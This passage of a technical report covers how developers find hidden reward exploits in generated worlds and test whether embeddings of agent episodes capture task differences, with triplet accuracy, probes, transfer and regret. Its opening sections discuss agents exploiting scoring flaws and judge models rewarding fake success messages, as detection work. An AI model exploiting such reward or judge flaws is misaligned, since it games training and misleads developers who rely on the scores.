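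An incentive leaves no trace in the data if no agent acts on it. Suppose a scoring exploit occurs in a fraction p of episodes. The probability that n independent episodes all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, a sample of 100 will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 episodes per world, or about 3 million across 10,000 worlds. If the exploit occurs once in 10,000 episodes, the same 95% chance requires about 30,000 episodes in a single world.

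If a reviewer finds no exploit in 100 episodes, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only exploits that occur in more than about 3% of episodes. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every exploit they see. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes and the reviewer recognises it only half the time, they would need to watch 598 episodes for a 95% chance of noticing it at least once.

The fraction p also depends on the agent as well as the world. An exploit that a half-trained agent stumbles on in 1% of episodes may become its normal behaviour once training has reinforced it. A low rate in early episodes is therefore weak evidence that further training in that world won't make exploits common.

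### Probing a world deliberately

Running more episodes of the same agent is an inefficient way to find rare incentives. A developer can do better by choosing agents, worlds and questions to reveal those incentives.

A developer can vary the policies by adding random button presses to a population of agents with different habits, but random presses work only for exploits that need a short sequence. If an exploit requires a particular sequence of 20 presses of two buttons, an agent pressing at random has about a one in a million chance of producing it in 20 presses.

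An agent trained hard on the reward may find exploits, but the developer needs a second measure of success, one the agent didn't train on, to recognise them. Episodes with a high reward and a poor result on that measure are the ones to inspect. If the agent finds no exploits, that is only weak evidence that none exist, since a more capable agent might still find one.

**Moved objects.** In a code world, a developer can move the coin by editing the level, and in a video world perhaps by changing the prompt. If the reward moves with the coin, it depends on the coin and not on the place. Brown and Young used a similar method to test agents, placing every pair of 24 objects in mazes and recording which one the agent reached first. They gave each object a score and modelled the chance of choosing one object over another from the difference between their scores, much as Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues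 do with ability and difficulty. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a developer wouldn't need to test every pair.

A program can also search for informative changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used variants of PLR and ACCEL that favour levels where the agent could earn much more than it does. An agent that ignores the coin earns less than it could wherever the coin has moved, so the search selects those levels more often. In one maze game, all the versions they tested prevented misgeneralisation when 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals, while random selection needed about 10%. A version that could edit ordinary levels into informative ones prevented it even when none of the original levels distinguished the goals.

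This search needs an estimate of the best possible return, and in a game with keys and chests, one method with a poor estimate did worse than random selection. It also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, which is doubtful when a judge model provides it.

**Constructed episodes.** A judge can score any video, including one that no agent produced. For COIN, a developer could submit a clip in which the agent touches the coin and turns back. A high score would mean reaching the door isn't necessary. In a second clip, the agent could wait for one press before walking, so that it reaches the coin on the fourth press instead of the third. If the score still rises when the agent touches the coin, the reward doesn't depend on the timing. A third clip could show a message announcing success while the agent stands still, to test whether text on the screen raises the score.

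Armstrong and colleagues used a person in a similar role. Their proprietary method, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions for CoinRun, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for collecting the coin. For each function, it constructed an image that would score highly, and the person picked the correct one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, without human input, collected it in 65.42%.

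A judge may give the same constructed clip different scores on different calls, so the developer should repeat each query. The judge may also respond oddly to a clip that looks edited. A high score for a constructed episode reveals an incentive only if an agent can produce a similar episode in the world. The developer can check this by training an agent to try.

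## Testing which representation captures the task

A developer who moves a coin or edits a rule to expose a hidden incentive creates a pair of worlds with one known difference. A collection of such pairs can also test whether an embedding's distances reflect the task or the scenery.

### Triplet accuracy

A matched triplet contains three worlds, and any world can be the anchor a. The positive p has the same dynamics and rewards as the anchor but looks different. The negative n looks the same as the anchor but differs in one other respect: the order of events, the agent's control, or what earns a reward. In the corridor, BASE can be the anchor, REDRAWN the positive, and REVERSED, CARRIED or COIN the negative.

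An embedding should place the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative. Over N triplets, its accuracy is

A = (1/N) Σ [d(a, p) < d(a, n)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds, ½ if the distances are equal and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5.

With one successful walk from each world, averaged frames score 0 on the three corridor triplets, because all three negatives have exactly the same embedding as BASE, while the ice cave's embedding differs. A score below 0.5 suggests that appearance outweighs everything else. Occupancy, with cell numbers as states and an agent that always presses right, gets REVERSED right and ties on CARRIED and COIN, for a score of (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 0.67. Adding an agent that always presses left breaks the tie for CARRIED and raises the score to 0.83, but COIN still has the same embedding as BASE. Developers should therefore report accuracy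 separately for each kind of negative.

The 95% margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points with 250 independent triplets and 14 with 50. Triplets that share an anchor are not independent. *DynaCue* (2026), a test for differences between groups of videos, handles a similar problem by shuffling group labels while keeping all the frames and scores from each video together. A developer can likewise keep each anchor together with its variants.

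A poor choice of negatives can reverse the result. Alrasheed and colleagues first built their hard pairs from the same action on different objects, such as taking a plate and taking a cup. The ratio of hard-pair to easy-pair separation was 1.44 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.84 to 0.87 for the V-JEPA models. But an encoder can distinguish a plate from a cup without encoding any motion. When the researchers switched to opposite actions on the same object, V-JEPA 2 came out ahead.

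Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) built 250 triplets of generated videos for *SemanticMoments*. In each triplet, the positive shows the reference's motion with one visual change, such as a new drawing style or a different moving object, and the negative shows the original scene with another motion. An embedding succeeded only if it placed the positive closer to the reference than every other video in the collection, which is harder than ranking it above a single negative. A second test used 40 real clips, with 1,000 candidates for each.

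| Embedding | New style | New moving object | Average of five changes | Real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 24% | 18% | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| VideoPrism | 22% | 28% | 54.4% | 12.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 46% | 72% | 74.4% | 27.5% |
| VideoMAE | 66% | 64% | 79.2% | 17.5% |
| I3D | 80% | 74% | 84.4% | 27.5% |
| DINOv2 with higher moments | 78% | 78% | 86.4% | 42.5% |

The last row is Huberman and colleagues' own method. For each patch of the picture, it computes the features' mean over time, their variance, and their average cubed deviation from the mean. It needs no training and did best overall, although on the real clips it beat V-JEPA 2 by only 17 successes to 11.

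An embedding built from these three statistics would still fail on REVERSED with an image encoder such as DINOv2, because none of the statistics depends on frame order. VideoMAE beats V-JEPA 2 on changes of style here, but V-JEPA 2 responds more strongly to reversal, so a test set needs both style-change and reversal triplets.

### Why agents, episode length and rendering must stay fixed

An episode depends on the agent as well as the world, so a change of agent can be mistaken for a change of world. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), classifiers used trajectory embeddings to identify which of 500 random agents had played a game. They were right more than 95% of the time in a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves.

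Adding more episodes from the same agent doesn't solve the problem, because averaging their embeddings can strengthen the agent's signature as well as the world's. *PlayerEmbed* (2026) describes an encoder that identifies video game players from their raw inputs, including 1,000 players absent from its training data. Averaging the embeddings of several sequences made identification more accurate. The same set of agents should therefore run in all three worlds of a triplet.

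An embedding can falsely appear to capture the task when it records only episode length. If episodes end when the agent earns its reward, a direct walk takes four presses in BASE and three in COIN, so such an embedding would separate the two. It would also separate BASE from a copy with a different time limit. Running every episode for the same number of steps, even after the reward, prevents this false success.

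A positive should differ from its anchor only in the planned change in appearance. Other rendering settings, including the camera, resolution, frame rate and scene size, should match. In *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025), mazes with rooms of the same size had more similar embeddings than mazes with the same number of rooms at different sizes. If every positive in a test set had larger rooms, the accuracy would partly measure sensitivity to room size.

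Running the same agents again in the anchor world with new random seeds also helps, because the distance between the two sets of runs shows how much of any other distance could be due to chance. The 250 triplets contain 750 worlds, so running five agents for four episodes in each world takes a manageable 15,000 episodes.

### Linear probes for task variables

An embedding that fails the triplet test may still contain the right information, which a linear probe can detect. Suitable targets for the probe include which object earns the reward, which direction leads to it, and whether the buttons affect where the agent goes.

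A probe's target must not be predictable from something simpler. Kim and colleagues trained probes to tell leftward from rightward motion, and SigLIP, which embeds each frame separately, scored 97.4%, against 98.8% for V-JEPA 2.1. The object's position at the first time step was enough to predict the direction. A probe for telling BASE from REVERSED has the same flaw, because the agent starts at opposite ends in the two. Varying the starting cell so that it no longer predicts the direction removes the shortcut.

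A probe should also be tested on scenery that it wasn't trained on. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compares video networks with recordings from a visual area of macaque monkeys' brains. The researchers trained decoders to identify the direction of motion in natural videos, then tested them on versions without the objects' appearance. Decoders that used the monkeys' neurons still worked, but those that used the networks fell to chance accuracy. For generated worlds, a developer could train the probe on forests and test it on ice caves, keeping all versions of any one world in either the training set or the test set.

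*GTASA* (Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu, 2026) compares six frozen encoders on 3,318 clips of scripted scenes in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Because the video comes from a game engine, the exact position of every character is known. The probes use attention, so they can extract more information than linear probes can. The table shows accuracy on five of the 11 tasks.

| Question | Guessing | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE V2 | DINOv2 |
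|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone move? | 50% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 73.3% |
| Did the marked character turn? | 50% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 58.6% |
| How far is the character from the camera? | 33.3% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| How far apart are two characters? | 33.3% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| Which of two is closer to the camera? | 50% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 54.1% |

The two video encoders were much better than DINOv2 at detecting movement. But all six encoders did poorly on spatial relations between characters, even though the probes could estimate one character's distance from the camera. This weakness on spatial relations is a bad sign for mapping tasks, because many tasks depend on whether the agent is next to a particular object. The clips contain no rewards or learning agents, so the comparison doesn't test whether an encoder captures a task as a whole.

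### Comparing distances with transfer and regret

Triplets depend on the developer's view of which worlds are alike, but transfer between worlds provides an independent check. The developer trains a separate agent in each of n worlds and tests every agent in all n, which takes n training runs and n² evaluations. If the embedding is useful for choosing training worlds, agents should improve more in worlds that are closer, in the embedding, to the one where they trained.

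The results need to distinguish gains from losses, because training in one world can make an agent worse in another. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with visual environments, training on a puzzle called spiral matrix raised accuracy by more than 20 points in another environment and lowered it by 1.8 points in a third.

In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) tested text-based profiles in this way. A language model tagged each rollout with behaviours from a list of 82, such as "repeats failed action", and the counts formed the environment's profile. They trained an agent only on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and measured its progress at 19 checkpoints in three other environments. The table gives the Spearman correlation between similarity to WebShop and improvement in reward. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when their order is the same and −1 when it is reversed.

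| Measure of similarity | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Good and bad behaviours | 0.60 |
| Bad behaviours only | 0.04 |
| Good behaviours only | −0.52 |
| Training gradients | 0.18 |

The full profile did best, but the evidence is limited. The correlation pools 57 measurements from only three environments, and dropping the bad behaviours reverses its sign. Gradients gave a weak result here, whereas Zhu and colleagues' selection method lost most of its advantage without them.

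*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result for comparing changes to an agent's weights. The researchers trained a separate policy on each of ten robot tasks. Tasks with similar weight updates tended to have similar patterns of transfer (average correlation 0.504, range 0.224 to 0.794). However, they compared updates by absolute cosine, which counts exactly opposite updates as identical, and this would be a serious fault on a map that has to separate BASE from REVERSED.

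In grid worlds, *CLIP-RL* (2025) trained embeddings of written instructions to reflect how similar the corresponding policies are. It reports that choosing a starting policy with these embeddings cut training time by about half, compared with choosing by language similarity alone.

Where rewards are known, regret is a more direct yardstick than transfer. If πᵢ is the best policy in world i, and Jᵢ the expected return there, then using world j's best policy in world i loses

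regret = (Jᵢ(πᵢ) − Jᵢ(πⱼ)) / (max Jᵢ − min Jᵢ),

or 0 if every policy in world i earns the same. The table assumes agents that ignore scenery and choose at random between equally good buttons.

| Variant | Regret of BASE's agent in the variant | Regret of the variant's agent in BASE |
|---|---|---|
| REDRAWN | 0 | 0 |
| REVERSED | 1 | 1 |
| CARRIED | 0 | 0.94 |
| COIN | 0 | 0.5 |

Regret can depend on direction, but an ordinary distance is the same both ways, so one option is to compare the distance with the larger of the two regrets. Measured by the larger regret, CARRIED is further from BASE than COIN is. The VAL reward distance reverses that order, with CARRIED at 0.5 and COIN at 0.59, so even a method that separates all the worlds correctly can misjudge how much the differences matter. Skalse and colleagues measured the correlation between reward distances and regret in random worlds,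 but no one seems to have done the same for embeddings of episodes from generated worlds.

### Two comparisons from agents acting in text

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) compares three ways of representing an episode by how well each predicts success. Three language models worked on customer-service, function-calling and medical-diagnosis tasks, with 50 attempts per task. A text encoder embedded every action and observation as a vector. The first representation averages these vectors, and the second sorts the steps into clusters and records the sequence of clusters. The third uses a trained transformer, which compares each new episode with the average successful and the average failed episode of the same task.

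The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, averaged over the three language models. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Tasks | Average vector | Clusters, no order | Clusters, up to pairs | Clusters, up to five in a row | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.876 | 0.935 |
| Function calling | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
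| Medical diagnosis | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.731 | 0.704 | 0.808 |

The trained encoder scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, often by a small margin. Including the order of the steps rarely helped. The encoder is not given the steps' positions, and adding them lowered its score in one test from 0.906 to 0.814. With positions added, shuffling the steps barely changed the score. Removing the attention between steps lowered the score to 0.803, so combining information from different steps mattered even without their order.

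The encoder also failed on unfamiliar kinds of task. When Gill and colleagues trained it on other benchmarks, it did no better than the same network with random weights, and usually worse. A developer could expect similar trouble when a generator starts producing a new type of world.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, wanted to choose a few coding tasks whose success rate matches that of a whole benchmark. They compared two representations using 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs. One joins five vectors, which are the mean and standard deviation of the steps and the first, middle and last steps. The other keeps the full sequence. The joined vector matched or beat the full sequence in most configurations. They always used the five parts together, so the result doesn't show which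 of them helped.

The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when 10% of the tasks are used to represent the rest. Each outcome group contains tasks with the same number of past successes.

| Way of choosing tasks | New model, same agent software | New agent software |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tasks | 7.30 | 7.20 |
| At random within outcome groups | 4.98 | 4.22 |
| Most typical joined vectors within outcome groups | 4.31 | 4.00 |
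| Clusters of similar behaviour | 5.26 | 4.48 |
| Best method without outcome groups or clusters | 6.34 | 5.73 |

Embeddings did better than choosing at random from all the tasks, even without past outcomes. But they beat random choice within outcome groups only when they also used those groups. Agents can behave alike on tasks with different success rates, so similar behaviour could not replace a record of success. The joined vector did better overall, but the best method in the last row used the full sequence.

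These results apply only partly to visual worlds. A text observation such as "payment refunded" records what an action achieved, so an unordered set of steps can preserve most of what happened, whereas a single frame rarely shows what led to it. For successful walks in BASE and REVERSED, only the first and last parts of the joined vector would differ. Neither study changed a task's appearance while keeping its rules, and both measured success rather than whether two tasks were the same.

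Before embedding a trajectory, Ayyad and colleagues removed words like "passed" and the names of code repositories to prevent leaks. The same precautions apply in a visual world, where a score counter or a success message could reveal the outcome.

### The five worlds in one table

The next table compares the representations with a map of incentives. On that map, REDRAWN should coincide with BASE, and the other variants should lie apart from BASE. "Yes" means one successful walk per world is enough, or the method needs no walk. A wrong press means pressing the left button in BASE and CARRIED.

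| Representation | REDRAWN together | REVERSED apart | CARRIED apart | COIN apart | Cost per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged frames | No | With the same agents in both | With a wrong press | No | One episode, an image model on 16 frames |
| Video encoder | No | Yes, by a small distance | With a wrong press | No | One episode, a video model on over 22 clips a minute |
| Occupancy | If the cells match | Yes | With a wrong press | No | One episode per agent, distance calculations |
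| Trajectory encoder | If trained to ignore scenery | Yes | With a wrong press | If it receives rewards | Episodes from shared agents, training a network |
| Agents' responses | If agents cope with both looks | Yes | With an agent that presses left | With an agent that turns back at the coin | One or more attempts by every agent |
| Text description | Without the setting | Yes | With a wrong press | With a reward log | One or more episodes, a language model to read them |
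| Reward distance (VAL) | If the cells match | Yes | Yes | Yes | No episodes in a small code world, otherwise many sampled transitions |

Running the same agents in every world improves even averaged frames. An agent that always presses right walks to the door in BASE but stands still in REVERSED, so the two worlds' average frames differ. The ice cave may still be further from BASE than both REVERSED and CARRIED are, in which case the triplet accuracy stays at 0.

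Embedding an episode often takes little compute compared with producing it. In Gill and colleagues' training experiments, the embedded text amounted to 2.4–3.0% of the tokens that the agents processed. Saving each episode's frames, actions and rewards lets a developer try several representations without running the agents again.

### Combining representations

No method based on episodes handles all four variants from one successful walk, so a developer may want to combine several. Joining their vectors end to end usually gives appearance too much weight. Suppose an image embedding has 768 coordinates and five agents' responses add five more. If every coordinate has a variance of 1 and they are uncorrelated, the images contribute 1,536 to the average squared distance between unrelated worlds and the responses contribute 10, so appearance makes up 99.4% of the total.

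It is better to compute a distance dₖ for each representation and divide it by mₖ, the median distance between unrelated worlds under that representation:

D = Σ wₖ dₖ/mₖ.

Equal weights can still give the wrong answer. If the forest and the ice cave differ as much as two unrelated scenes, REDRAWN's scaled distance from BASE is 1 for appearance and 0 for reward. COIN's is 0 for appearance and 0.59/0.71 = 0.83 for reward, where 0.59 is the VAL distance and 0.71 is the typical value for unrelated reward functions. Equal weights therefore place REDRAWN further from BASE than COIN. COIN and CARRIED are both further from BASE than REDRAWN only if the weight on appearance is less than 0.70 times the weight on reward.

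Matched triplets can supply the weights. The developer fixes the sum of the weights at 1, allows none to be negative, and minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(D(a, p) − D(a, n))).

The loss falls as positives move closer to the anchor than negatives. The final accuracy must be measured on new triplets, preferably with different scenery and tasks. Huberman and colleagues' results illustrate both the benefit of weights and the need for new data. On their 40 real clips, the success rate was 12.5% with the average alone, 30% with all three statistics weighted equally, and 42.5% with weights of 1, 8 and 4. The last improvement amounts to five clips, and all comparisons used the same 40.

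A missing measurement should not count as a distance of 0, because 0 would mean the worlds are identical. If a video world has no reward function, the developer can compare it with another world using only the representations available for both, and mark the result as less certain.

Sometimes the developer can avoid weighting appearance by grouping worlds by incentive first and comparing scenery only within each group. Differences in scenery then cannot put two worlds with the same incentive in separate groups. Ayyad and colleagues' best method similarly uses outcomes first and embeddings second. To build a training set, a developer could take a forest, an ice cave and a city from each incentive group.
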